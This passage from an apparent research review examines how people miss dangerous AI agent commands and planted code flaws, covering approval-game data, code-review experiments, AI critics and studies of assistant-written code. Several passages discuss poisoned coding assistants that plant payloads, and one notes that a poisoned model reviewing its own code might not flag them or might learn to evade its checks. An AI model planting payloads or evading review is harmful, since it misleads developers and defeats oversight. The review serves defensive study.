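The miss rate fell over the first few commands of a run and then rose towards the end. The author grouped runs by the number of commands completed, leaving out players who had blocked everything, and found this pattern in every group. scalex.dev describes the late rise as fatigue within the sixty seconds, but the August analysis also suggests that players hurried to score a few more points as the clock ran down.

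The freezing penalty could produce part of the rise even if players were neither tired nor hurried. Suppose each command takes five seconds and a mistake freezes the game for two more. A run then ends without another decision if fewer than five seconds remain after a correct answer, or fewer than seven after a mistake, so a mistake is about 1.4 times as likely as a correct answer to be the last of a run. With a constant miss rate of 30%, the miss rate for threats in last position would be 37.5%. This effect can't explain a rise that began several commands earlier.

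Randomly assigning players to a one-minute or two-minute game would help separate the other explanations. Misses should start to rise after about the same number of commands in both groups if players were tiring, but later in the longer game if they were hurrying to beat the clock.

### A third missed, or 86%

Players missed about 34% of threats. When Anthropic's testers met one clearly dangerous command, they missed it 86% of the time. Because that command was clearly dangerous, the best comparison may be with the game's obviously destructive commands, of which players missed only 11.7%. The two groups differed in who they were, which commands they saw, how often they saw a threat, whether they expected one, and what else they had to do.

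About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, compared with less than 2% for a tester who saw the dangerous command after fifty routine prompts. Several commenters thought the high share of threats made the game too easy, since real fatigue comes from approving hundreds of safe commands in a working day.

Laboratory research supports them up to a point. In visual search experiments, people look for a target among other items, as airport staff look for weapons in X-rays of luggage. Caruso and colleagues cite studies in which misses rose from 10% to 30–40% when researchers changed only how often a target appeared. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives miss rates of 40% or more for untrained people when at most one display in ten has a target. According to Caruso and colleagues, misses rise mainly because people demand more evidence before they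 report a target, so false alarms usually fall.

Rarity might explain part of the gap. By a rough calculation, if rarity shifted the players' criterion as far as it did in those laboratory studies, their overall miss rate would rise from 34% to between 63% and 73%. Their miss rate for obviously destructive commands would rise from 11.7% to between 33% and 44%. Both ranges are below 86%, although the testers' threats were also rarer than many of the laboratory targets.

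Rarity may also affect people less outside the laboratory. In some of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues review, rarity increased misses only when participants learned after each answer whether they were right, which taught them how rare targets were. A developer who approves a command often gets no such feedback. But Dewis, Hout and colleagues found the effect without feedback in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026). Their 60 participants searched for a T among Ls in 1,420 displays, with a target in either 10% or 50% of them. The researchers occasionally asked participants whether their minds had wandered, and in most of their analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses. A developer's mind could easily wander during a long series of routine prompts, but a one-minute game leaves little time for that.

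**Forewarning.** Players knew they were looking for dangerous commands. In the experiment *Phishing for the Truth*, 117 people managed 50 emails, and only half of them knew the study was about phishing. The informed half took longer and were significantly better at telling phishing from real emails, not just more willing to call an email fraudulent.

People who know to look for threats still miss many of them. Participants in *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, who also knew what they were looking for, judged about three in four emails correctly. Those in the study by Jones and colleagues missed a third of the phishing emails and rejected about 31% of the genuine ones. People who decided on every action in Ting Yan's experiment missed about 40% of the threats. The game's result is therefore typical of tasks with frequent threats, while the testers' result is unusual.

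False-alarm rates could help distinguish these two explanations. If rarity had made the testers reluctant to call anything dangerous, they should have blocked very few harmless commands. If they did badly because nobody had warned them, they should have been worse at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones, and so might have blocked harmless commands about as often as forewarned people do. But the overall false-alarm rates for the two groups are not public.

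Players only had to judge commands, and they lost points and time for each mistake. The testers had coding work to finish, and each prompt interrupted it. Blocking a command could delay that work, while approving one had no visible penalty. None of the email studies tests this difference, because their participants also had little to do besides deal with emails.

Researchers could separate the three explanations by giving everyone the same commands and randomly varying how common the threats were, whether participants were warned, and whether they also had code to write. Until someone does, Anthropic's figure is probably the better guide to everyday supervision, where threats are rare and developers get no warning and are busy with other work. The game is more useful for comparing commands, which is how its author recommends using the data.

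## Planted flaws in code review, with and without a warning to look for them

Everyone who played the approval game knew there were threats to find, so we can't tell from the game how much that knowledge helped. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of a warning in code review, where one programmer reads another's changes before they go into a product. They asked some reviewers, chosen at random, to focus on security. Of these, 72% found at least one of two planted flaws, compared with 24% of those who weren't asked. No AI assistant was involved, and the reviewers' only task was to read the code.

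### A request to focus on security

The 150 participants reviewed code online. About 71% had at least three years of professional experience, and 65% reviewed code every day. All of them saw the same 160 lines of Java, which let people register for a web service. The researchers had planted two flaws:

- The log flaw (CWE-209) was in the code that handles database errors. When a query failed, the program copied it into a log file, including the user's email address and unencrypted password. Anyone who could read the log could read the password.
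- The MD5 flaw (CWE-327) was in how the program protected stored passwords. Instead of the password itself, a program should store a hash, a scrambled version that is hard to reverse. MD5 is an old hashing method that computers can run very quickly, so a thief with a copy of the database can test huge numbers of guesses.

The researchers told everyone to take the review seriously and to assume that the code worked. One group got no further instructions. A second group was told that the researchers were interested in security issues and read a definition of a vulnerability. The other two groups got the same security instruction plus a checklist. One group's checklist had 22 general items, and the other's had 7 items tailored to this code. The researchers didn't tell anyone that the code definitely had a flaw.

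| Group | People | Found the log flaw | Found the MD5 flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| No security instruction | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Security instruction | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Instruction and general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Instruction and tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |
| Everyone | 150 | 55 (37%) | 80 (53%) |

The paper prints 61% for the tailored group's MD5 result, but 28 of 41 is 68%. The overall rates of 37% and 53% are easy to misread because 117 of the 150 reviewers had been asked to focus on security. The first row better shows what happens when nobody mentions security.

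Braz and colleagues report that reviewers with the instruction were eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. The abstract calls this a probability, but it is an odds ratio. The odds are the number of people who found a flaw divided by the number who didn't. With the instruction, 84 people found at least one flaw and 33 found neither. Without it, 8 found at least one and 25 found neither:

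(84 ÷ 33) ÷ (8 ÷ 25) = 2.55 ÷ 0.32 ≈ 8

The share of people who found a flaw tripled, from 24% to 72%, while the odds of finding one rose about eightfold. The two figures differ because odds ratios are close to ratios of shares only when the outcome is rare in both groups.

Tripling the detection rate is still a large effect for a measure that takes so little effort. Detection of the MD5 flaw also roughly tripled. Detection of the log flaw rose about fifteenfold, but that figure depends on the one uninstructed reviewer who found it. The exact 95% confidence interval for the uninstructed group's detection rate runs from 0.1% to 16%, so the true increase could be much smaller.

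Dropout could explain some of the difference. Of the 522 people who opened the link, 165 completed every step, and the paper doesn't report dropout by group. If people with little interest in security were more likely to quit when asked for a security review, those who stayed would have been unusually good at it.

The researchers also didn't count false alarms. Greater readiness to complain could explain part of the effect, if some reviewers who weren't given the instruction saw MD5 and didn't think it worth a comment. It is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because random suspicion would rarely lead someone to name MD5 as the problem.

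### Not looking and not knowing

After the review, the researchers showed participants both flaws and asked why they had found or missed them. Uninstructed reviewers who missed the log flaw mostly said they had been concentrating on something other than security (nine mentions) or had overlooked the line (six). Less often, they cited a lack of knowledge (four). One person had been "optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security", but would probably have missed the flaw anyway.

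The most common reason given for missing the MD5 flaw was a lack of knowledge or experience, with ten mentions. Focusing on other things was mentioned five times, and wrong assumptions about the code four times. Three people said that finding such a flaw wasn't their responsibility, including one who assumed there would be a separate security assessment.

Reviewers who had the instruction but no checklist mentioned focusing on other things only once as a reason for missing the log flaw. They still mainly attributed missing MD5 to a lack of knowledge or experience. These answers are consistent with the instruction changing what people looked for but not what they knew. But reviewers gave these reasons afterwards, and they may have found it easier to admit that they weren't looking for a flaw than that they didn't know about it.

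The 2021 experiment by Braz and colleagues, which compared SQL injection with a missing check for negative numbers, provides behavioural evidence. After the first review, the researchers told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, but not what kind or where. The 80 people who had missed it could then look at the code again.

| Outcome | SQL injection (80 people) | Missing check (66 people) |
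|---|---|---|
| Found in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found only after the warning | 13 (16%) | 7 (11%) |
| Never found | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

The 20 people who succeeded on the second attempt evidently had enough knowledge to find the flaw. Most said they had needed a reminder to think about security. A few had already noticed the SQL injection but weren't confident that it was a problem until they were warned. After the warning, reviewers found nearly half of the missed SQL injections (13 of 28) but only 7 of the 52 missed checks.

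The reasons the other 60 failed are less clear. Those who never found the SQL injection mostly blamed a lack of knowledge or experience. Those who never found the missing check gave more varied reasons, including inattention (ten mentions), a focus on other aspects of the code (nine) and a lack of knowledge (six). Another eight mentions came from people who mistook an ordinary bug, which the researchers had also planted, for the vulnerability. They may have stopped searching once they found it.

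The second review had no control group, and people who read the same code twice may find more without any warning. But rereading alone may not have helped much, because 76 people found the ordinary bug in the first review and nobody did in the second. However, people who had just been told to search for a vulnerability may not have bothered to report an ordinary bug. The 2022 experiment avoids this problem because it assigned participants at random, and its result also suggests that a warning helps.

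The security specialists who accepted poisoned code in the study by Oh and colleagues may also have failed to use what they knew, since most of them knew about the issues when asked. In the 2021 experiment, participants who said they actively considered vulnerabilities while writing code were more likely to find the flaw in the first review, and so were those who reviewed code often. Years of professional experience made no significant difference. The 2022 experiment found the same link with considering vulnerabilities while coding, but only for the log flaw. The 2022 participants described their habits after seeing what they had missed, which may have influenced their answers.

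### What a checklist added

Checklists might help reviewers who forget about security. Braz and colleagues shortened a 78-item list from OWASP, an organisation that publishes guidance on web security, to 22 items for one group and 7 for the other. Both versions had items that pointed towards the two planted flaws, and the experiment's website warned reviewers who had left items unanswered.

Neither checklist significantly improved detection over the instruction alone. In the two checklist groups combined, 46% of reviewers found the log flaw and 63% found the MD5 flaw, compared with 46% and 61% of those given only the instruction. The groups are too small to rule out a useful benefit, though. For the MD5 flaw, a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 16 percentage points worse with a checklist to 21 points better.

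Of the 76 people with a checklist, 32 said it helped. One went back to the logging code after reading the relevant item and saw the password there. Another searched the web to find out how strong MD5 was. But others had found the flaws before they used the list, and a few read it only after the review or ignored it.

A checklist item about weak algorithms can't help a reviewer who believes MD5 is strong. One participant with a checklist considered the algorithm and decided it was "a good choice". Several others complained that the list wasn't specific enough about this flaw. Naming every outdated algorithm would solve that problem but would soon make the list too long to use, and software is better suited to this kind of lookup.

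### An AI critic beside the reviewer

An AI critic, a model that reads code and comments on its faults, could in principle help with both causes of a miss by pointing to a line the reviewer skipped and explaining why it is dangerous. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, describes an early test of a critic based on GPT-4.

Contractors planted subtle bugs, not only security flaws, in code that ChatGPT had written, mostly in Python. Other contractors then reviewed the code, either from scratch or starting from a draft review containing the critic's comments. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and usually spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. They could run the code and look things up.

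The critic alone caught many more planted bugs than the contractors alone. Contractors who started from its comments caught about as many as the critic. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that other contractors who compared the reviews preferred the assisted ones to the unassisted ones more than 60% of the time.

McAleese and colleagues asked the people planting bugs to choose ones that a critic missed in at least one of three attempts, which should have made the test harder for the critic. But they also trained the critic on the same sort of planted bugs, which should have made it easier. An ordinary version of ChatGPT without this training also caught many more bugs than the contractors did, so the training can't account for the whole gap.

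The contractors failed in ways similar to the reviewers in the Zurich experiments. The researchers attribute the failures mainly to people writing short reviews with few comments, then to missing knowledge, for example of a particular Python library, and then to the difficulty of the bugs.

Contractors assisted by the critic invented more problems and made more trivial complaints than contractors working alone, but fewer than the critic did by itself. They often deleted the critic's comments but less often added their own. Some invented problems remained in the reviews, and OpenAI acknowledges that its trainers sometimes made mistakes after reading them. Longer reviews from the critic caught more real bugs but also contained more spurious ones.

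*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reported a less encouraging result with 29 experienced developers. The researchers planted 48 problems in 12 small programs, including duplicated code, misleading comments and logic errors. They assigned each developer three reviews: one from scratch, one starting from comments by ChatGPT, and one starting from comments that covered every planted problem. They had written this last set of comments themselves but presented it as automatically generated.

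Developers found a median of 50% of the planted problems, whether they reviewed the code from scratch or with ChatGPT's comments. ChatGPT's reviews already contained 42% on average, so the developers added very little, and they mostly commented on lines that ChatGPT had flagged. Their final reviews were longer and raised more minor issues, but they caught no more of the serious ones and took no less time. When developers were given a review that listed every planted problem, they usually kept them all, but this didn't save time either because they still had to check the comments against the code.

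The sample is small, and by the researchers' own statistical model, ChatGPT's comments could have halved or doubled the odds of finding a given problem. Still, the two studies can be reconciled, because assisted reviewers in both ended up close to what the AI had found. Following the AI helped OpenAI's contractors, since the critic found more than they did alone, but it didn't help the experienced developers, who found at least as much alone as ChatGPT did.

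If this pattern holds for security, an AI critic is most useful when it catches the payload, and its comments on other lines may draw the reviewer's attention away from any payload it misses. In *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, Amro and Alalfi (2025) tested a commercial AI reviewer on code with known vulnerabilities. It frequently missed SQL injection and cross-site scripting and commented mainly on minor issues such as style and typos. They tested one product in 2025, and models have improved considerably since. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automatic review only after people have submitted their own comments. This would let them search independently, whatever the model's quality.

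OpenAI has since built a reviewer that can read a whole project and run its code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, say that they deliberately accepted fewer catches in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy tool. In their account, a comment is worth making only if

P(correct) × benefit − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

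is greater than zero. Suppose that checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm costs another 10 in lost trust and distraction. If a real bug would waste an hour, the comment is worthwhile when it has at least a 21% chance of being right. If a real flaw would cost 100 hours, a chance of about 0.25% is enough. A threshold that suits everyday bugs could therefore hide warnings about a planted flaw that are well worth checking.

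The deployed reviewer comments on 36% of the code changes written entirely by OpenAI's cloud coding agent, and 46% of those comments lead the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. Authors can ignore a correct warning or follow a wrong one, so the share of comments that lead to changes may differ from the share that are correct. Developers interviewed or surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) complained that AI reviewers missed important issues, commented too much and got things wrong because they lacked context about the project.

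Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk, because a team may treat a review without comments as proof that the code is safe. OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write code and to review it. The company watches for signs that the model is learning to evade its own checks and has seen none so far. But if an attacker had poisoned such a model, its review might not flag the payload it had written. A critic built on a different model would be a more independent check.

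### From reviewing code to accepting it

Participants in these review experiments only had to read code. A programmer who accepts a suggestion is usually trying to finish something else, and the suggestion seems to help. Results for SQL injection give a rough idea of how much this difference could matter. In the 2021 experiment, 35% of reviewers missed the flaw before anyone mentioned a vulnerability, while in the study by Oh and colleagues, nearly nine in ten developers submitted a vulnerable query. The participants and tasks differed, so the gap can't be attributed to reading alone, but it is consistent with the idea that people building software overlook flaws they would catch in a review.

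Some differences favour the programmer over the reviewer. Unless it comes from a coding agent, a single suggestion may be much shorter than 160 lines, and the programmer knows what it is supposed to do. A developer may also have to answer for a breach, while reviewers in an online experiment have no stake in the code.

A security instruction probably doesn't work as well for someone writing code as for someone reviewing it. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers completed tasks with and without GitHub Copilot, knowing that the researchers would evaluate security. Only a few explicitly considered security while using Copilot, and nobody produced a fully secure program with or without it. The instruction may still have helped, since producing a fully secure program is much harder than spotting one flaw. The study can't measure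 the instruction's effect because every participant received it.

The results for MD5 are closer to each other. In the 2022 experiment, 38% of reviewers asked to focus on security missed it, and about a third of the warned freelancers in the study by Naiakshina and colleagues accepted it. In both studies, some people probably paid attention to security but didn't know that MD5 was unsuitable.

Participants in all of these studies received the instruction shortly before a task that contained a flaw. A company's general advice to watch for insecure suggestions would have to stay effective for months, while programmers reviewed mostly harmless code. Laboratory studies of searches for rare targets suggest that people would miss more flaws under those conditions. A reminder attached only to the few suggestions that handle passwords, queries or keys might remain more effective than a general rule.

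## Security experiments with assistants that nobody poisoned

Programmers also accept insecure code from assistants that nobody has tampered with. Neither Oh and colleagues nor Yan and colleagues compared a poisoned assistant with an ordinary one on the same task. The best available guide to the harm poisoning adds is therefore a separate set of experiments, most of which compared ordinary assistants with no assistant. People with an assistant wrote less secure code in one early experiment but may have written slightly more secure code in a recent one.

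### Two early results that seem to conflict

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 33 people an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex and had another 14 work without one. About 85% of the participants were students. Everyone had up to two hours for a set of short tasks, could search the web, and knew the tasks were related to security. The table covers the five tasks the researchers analysed and leaves out answers that were only partly secure or that they couldn't judge.

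| Task | Secure, with assistant | Secure, without | Insecure, with assistant | Insecure, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% | 52% | 14% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% | 73% | 50% |
| Add a record to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% | 36% | 21% |
| Format a number (C) | 21% | 14% | 33% | 43% |

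Many participants checked only that the code worked. In the signing task, one received a correct but insecure answer that was missing an import. The participant used the error messages to find the missing library, wrote tests for correctness, and submitted the code once it passed. The assistant often chose libraries whose own documentation warns that they are insecure, but people who rely on the assistant may never read those warnings.

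The evidence is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. When Perry and colleagues adjusted for participants' backgrounds and for testing several tasks, the assistant had no significant effect on any single task, and its effect across all tasks narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056). Before these adjustments, a gap as large as the one in insecure encryption code would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. The paper also gives two figures for the share of vulnerable SQL queries without an assistant, 7% in the text and 21% in the table of results. If the table is right, chance would produce a gap that large between the groups about half the time.

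On every task, participants with the assistant were on average more confident that their code was secure than those without it. Among participants whose encryption code was insecure, the average confidence rating was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without, but the control group had only two such people. Participants who wrote secure code also trusted the assistant less. In the file task, their average trust rating was 1.5, compared with 4.0 for those with insecure code. However, only four people with the assistant solved that task securely, and they gave their ratings afterwards. Their distrust may have been a result of catching a bad suggestion rather than the reason they caught it.

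Participants without security experience copied 25% of the assistant's SQL answers into their programs, while those with experience copied 7%. For encryption, the shares were 22% and 9%. The two groups hardly differed in the signing and file tasks.

Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. They had 58 people, nearly all students, write a shopping list program in C. It stored the items in a linked list, a chain of records in which each holds the memory address of the next. Participants had two weeks to write eleven functions on their own computers. A random half received suggestions from a smaller Codex model as they typed. Three of the researchers read all the code without knowing who had used the assistant, and counted the flaws per line.

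By this measure, the assistant did no visible harm. In functions that passed the tests, the assisted group averaged 22% fewer severe flaws per line. Later papers, including *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, describe the result as an increase of at most 10%, but 10% was a margin that Sandoval and colleagues chose, not an increase they measured. They tested whether the data were good enough to conclude that

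average flaw rate with the assistant < 1.10 × average flaw rate without it

For severe flaws, they could conclude this about functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but the result for functions that also passed the tests narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.06). Working functions matter more because people are more likely to put them into a product.

The result also depends on counting flaws per line. The assisted group averaged 2.24 severe flaws per working function, slightly more than the other group's 2.14. They wrote longer programs, which lowers the rate per line. They also finished more functions, so their working code contained 278 severe flaws, compared with 180 for the other group. A company that uses an assistant to produce more code could end up with more flaws even if the rate stays the same.

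Sandoval and colleagues traced 36% of the assisted group's flaws to suggestions, which had supplied about 34% of the code, so the assistant's code was about as flawed as the participants' own. A common bug was storing the address of an item's name instead of copying the name, which can make the program read memory it has already released. Although no attacker was involved, this bug ended up in the final code of 24 of the 29 people with the assistant. For 17 of them it had first appeared in a suggestion, and 20 had accepted at least one suggestion that contained it.

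### Why the results differ

Differences between the tasks explain much of the disagreement. Most of the short tasks used by Perry and colleagues depend on choosing the right cipher, library or function, so a single bad suggestion can make the whole answer insecure. In the C project, participants could make memory errors in nearly every function. Those without an assistant already made about two severe errors per function, so bad suggestions may have made less difference.

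The programming language matters too. Perry and colleagues also found no clear harm in their one C task, and they note the similarity to the shopping list experiment. But their assistant often answered in JavaScript or Go, and nobody copied its output directly in that task. In the shopping list experiment, the assistant was continuing an existing C file, and participants regularly used its suggestions. The two C results may therefore have different causes. Jost and colleagues describe a third experiment, in which 25 students and professionals wrote C with and without GitHub Copilot. Access to Copilot was associated with more secure code on harder problems and made no difference on easier ones.

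Differences between the participants probably explain little, since both samples consisted mainly of students. Two weeks may have left more time to find mistakes than two hours, but neither team varied the time. The teams also used different measures: Perry and colleagues counted people whose whole answer was secure, while Sandoval and colleagues counted flaws per line and tolerated an increase up to a small margin. The results are compatible, because the overall effect just missed significance in one study and the other could only partly rule out an increase beyond its margin.

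Both teams used models from 2022, which are far weaker than current assistants, so their percentages are little evidence of how much insecure code people accept today.

### A newer assistant and a possible gain

The 159 developers in the 2026 experiment by Jost and colleagues built a small web application where users log in and manage a list of links. One group used the free version of Google's Gemini, another used the paid version, and a third used no AI. The researchers asked everyone to pay attention to security and gave each working program a score from 0 to 5, with one point for each type of flaw it avoided.

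The average score was 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with the free version and 2.26 with the paid one. Chance could explain these differences (p = 0.077), but they are in the opposite direction from those Perry and colleagues found. The biggest gain was in password storage, which was insecure in 19 of 47 programs written without AI and 17 of 91 written with Gemini. This was the largest of five differences, so luck may have exaggerated it. Gemini made almost no difference to cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile website makes a visitor's browser send a request the visitor didn't intend. More than nine in ten programs in every group were vulnerable to it.

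If ordinary assistants make password storage safer, an experiment that compares a poisoned assistant with no assistant will underestimate the damage. A programmer using the poisoned assistant would be given a flaw and would also miss the good advice that a clean one would have given. The underestimate will grow as assistants improve.

Researchers can't fill the gap with a figure from another experiment, because the rate of insecure code varies too much between experiments. Without an assistant, 9 of 10 developers in the study by Oh and colleagues wrote a query vulnerable to SQL injection, compared with 3 of 14 in Perry and colleagues' study and 10 of 47 in Jost and colleagues'. Participants in the last two studies knew that security mattered, which may have helped them as it helped code reviewers, but the tasks and programming languages also differed.

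### Copilot and two Java security interfaces

The 44 developers in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* were freelancers, and their version of GitHub Copilot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The tasks used programming interfaces that handle security:

- **JSSE**, Java's standard library for encrypted connections. Participants wrote the code that connects an application securely to a server.
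- **Google OAuth**, which lets an application use someone's Google data without learning their password. Participants wrote the authorisation step for a program that counts unread emails.

Each person did one task with Copilot and the other without. The researchers balanced the order and the pairing of task and tool, so 22 people did each task with Copilot and 22 without. This kept the tool's effect separate from the task's. Participants had two hours in total and knew that security would count.

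| Result | With Copilot | Without Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| JSSE: working programs | 22 of 22 | 22 of 22 |
| JSSE: average time | 14 minutes | 26 minutes |
| OAuth: working programs | 20 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| OAuth: average time | 23 minutes | 62 minutes |
| JSSE: outdated or unspecified protocol version | 18 | 19 |
| JSSE: accepts any certificate | 1 | 2 |
| JSSE: doesn't check the server's name | 22 | 22 |
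| OAuth: sends data unencrypted | 0 | 2 |

Copilot doubled the number of working OAuth programs, and the effect remained significant after the researchers accounted for participants' experience (p = 0.007). But Copilot barely changed the programs' security. Every program the researchers assessed had at least one flaw. None of the OAuth programs included PKCE, which checks that the application finishing a login is the one that started it. They also all lacked the "state" value, which ties Google's reply to the user's session.

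The flaws are not equally serious. A program that accepts any certificate will connect to an impostor, while one that doesn't specify a protocol version may still use a safe one by default. When every program counts as insecure, researchers can't tell from the overall share whether Copilot helped or harmed. They couldn't detect the effect of a poisoned assistant that way either, because the share is already 100%. To detect poisoning, they have to track a particular planted flaw that people seldom introduce themselves.

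For example, only 3 of the 44 developers turned off the certificate check, and just one of them was using Copilot. In the study by Yan and colleagues, all ten programmers kept a payload that turned off a similar check. The two studies used different languages, and the Java researchers had set up the machines so that the default check would succeed, which removed a common reason to disable it. Even so, the difference is so large that the poisoned suggestion very probably caused most of those ten flaws.

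Few participants realised that their code was insecure. They completed 88 tasks in total and disagreed only 11 times with the statement that they had solved the task securely. Eight of those answers followed tasks without Copilot and three followed tasks with it, but the researchers found no significant effect of Copilot.

Only two developers asked Copilot about security on their own initiative. Another five used security-related wording, mostly copied from the task. One of the two told Copilot to act as a security expert, but its first answer still had all three JSSE flaws. When the developer asked it to check again, it restored the certificate check. The other asked for a security review, received useful advice and stopped without acting on it.

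Many developers could have improved their code by adding a one-sentence request for a security review. After the experiment, the researchers added such a request to 38 of the saved conversations. Copilot fixed 13 of the 14 problems with the protocol version and the one disabled certificate check, and it added the missing server name check in 42% of cases. It didn't mention the missing PKCE check or state value.

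### The engineer who noticed a missing permission check

Programmers who know about security don't always ask for it. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional engineers about security and then watched 14 of them code with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None mentioned security in their first prompt, although they had just been discussing it. Only two caught a security problem that the task hadn't pointed out.

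One of them, P10, had about a year and a half of professional experience and had chosen to build a feature for updating user profiles. The AI's code took the user's ID from the incoming request without checking whose account it was, so anyone could change another person's profile by sending that person's ID. P10 noticed this immediately, without a warning or hint from the tool.

The other, P12, had three years of experience and was fixing a bug in a file upload function. After the fix, he asked the AI whether any security concerns remained, and it pointed out the risk of attacks that overload the server, which he admitted he hadn't thought of. Asking was a good habit, but it depended on an assistant that hadn't been poisoned, while P10's method would also work with a poisoned one.

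Bappy and colleagues conclude that specific security knowledge and checking habits mattered more than seniority or how early in their careers people had started using AI. They note that P10 caught a flaw that more senior participants missed. But participants chose their own tasks, so the comparison is very small. Only six worked on the profile feature, and three of those had more experience than P10 (four or five years each).

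The sample is also too small to show that experience makes no difference. The researchers divided participants into three groups by when they entered the profession, and four of the 14 in the coding sessions started their careers with AI. Even if both successes had come from those four, chance would produce that result about 7% of the time. Some participants may have cared less than they would at work. One said he was satisfied with his result in the study but wouldn't be in his actual job.

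Larger studies give some indirect support to the idea that specific knowledge helps. In the experiment by Jost and colleagues, developers who reported security experience scored slightly lower than those who reported none (1.95 compared with 2.20), but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The reported experience could be anything from a single course to a job in security, so it is a poor measure of whether someone knew the flaws in question. In the study by Perry and colleagues, participants who had taken a security class did somewhat better (p = 0.049).

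A direct test would measure whether each person knows the particular flaw and whether they catch it. The researchers would have to ask about the flaw after the task or long before it, to avoid giving it away.

### Showing what else the model could have written

An assistant can point out where a choice matters instead of relying on programmers to ask about security. *HILDE* (Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this. A language model writes code in small pieces, calculating probabilities for several possible next pieces at each step. Most assistants show only the resulting code, but HILDE also highlights important choices and shows the programmer what the model might have written instead. A second model explains how each alternative differs. For example, a programmer storing passwords can see that the suggested hashing function is weak and select a stronger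 one, and HILDE then adjusts the rest of the code to fit.

Eighteen people, 16 of them students, each did two tasks with HILDE and two with an ordinary assistant based on the same model. Half used HILDE first. The ordinary assistant could also show up to five complete versions of its answer, but without highlights or explanations. The researchers told participants to submit code they would be comfortable publishing, but didn't tell them to focus on security.

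Participants' code averaged 31% fewer vulnerabilities with HILDE than with the ordinary assistant (2.67 versus 3.89, p = 0.01). Participants deliberately repaired 42 insecure suggestions, 71% of them with HILDE. Every password solution written with the ordinary assistant used insecure hashing, because that assistant suggested only one method and nobody found a better one. Several people took the repetition as a sign that the method was standard.

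With HILDE, participants spent an average of 76 seconds on a suggestion before accepting it, compared with 36 seconds with the ordinary assistant. The average task took 8.6 minutes instead of 6.6, although this difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053). Ratings of mental effort were almost identical, but a few people found the highlights overwhelming, and some preferred the ordinary assistant when they wanted a quick answer. The paper also reports that trust in AI-written code was significantly higher with HILDE, but the averages it gives are lower with HILDE (3.39) than without it (3.72).

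The experiment favoured HILDE in some ways. The researchers chose tasks that were likely to produce insecure suggestions and tuned the tool slightly towards security choices. Its highlights therefore also warned programmers at the right line, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the value of the alternatives HILDE offered. Even so, when the task was to restrict access to one folder, no HILDE user fully blocked shortcuts to files elsewhere. The only person who did was using the ordinary assistant and had consulted outside documentation.

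Anaya González and colleagues didn't test a poisoned model. HILDE might help against one, because its second model rates how important each choice is and explains the alternatives. If the second model is sound, it could draw attention to a payload even when the first model gives that payload a high probability. But the alternatives come from the first model. If poisoning has made the safe option so unlikely that it doesn't appear among them, the programmer can't select it and the second model can't compare the payload with it. A second model from the same compromised supplier might not help at all. HILDE also couldn't catch code that a tampered browser swaps in afterwards.

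## Whether urgency, reputation and an AI label change how carefully code is read

Programmers who used HILDE spent about twice as long on each suggestion and submitted fewer vulnerabilities. Two eye-tracking experiments found that a label such as "high priority" or "AI-generated" can also make people look at code for longer. One found no clear improvement in how many errors they caught, and the other didn't measure this.

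### What an eye tracker records

An eye tracker below the monitor records where a person is looking many times a second, and software matches each position to a line of code. Eyes move across a screen in jumps called saccades. People take in most information during the pauses between jumps, called fixations, which last at least a fifth of a second. Researchers add up the fixations on each part of the screen, such as a function or a test. Short saccades suggest line-by-line reading, while long ones suggest skimming.

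These recordings can reveal behaviour that people don't report. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which every participant looked at the code authors' profile pictures, though only 2% said they had.

However, readers who look at a flaw for longer don't necessarily detect it. A long fixation can mean that the reader is being careful, or that the code is hard to understand. An expert may spot a flaw in seconds, while someone without the relevant knowledge may never recognise it. Many reviewers who missed the MD5 flaw said they lacked that knowledge.

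### Urgent patches and senior authors

In *An Eye for Trust*, Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026) asked 37 students, most of them graduate students, to review six patches, which are small code changes that fix bugs. The bugs came from the real history of JFreeChart, an open-source Java library for drawing charts. Each patch came with a report that gave its priority as high or low and described its author as either a "Senior Developer" paid $100 an hour or a "Developer" paid $40. The researchers varied these labels while keeping the code the same. Participants had ten minutes per patch and didn't know the study's goal.

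| Average result | High priority | Low priority | p | Senior author | Junior author | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the task | 449 s | 406 s | 0.04 | 429 s | 420 s | 0.9 |
| Total fixation time | 271 s | 236 s | 0.03 | 257 s | 252 s | 0.8 |
| Patches accepted | 56% | 50% | 0.5 | 54% | 57% | 0.9 |
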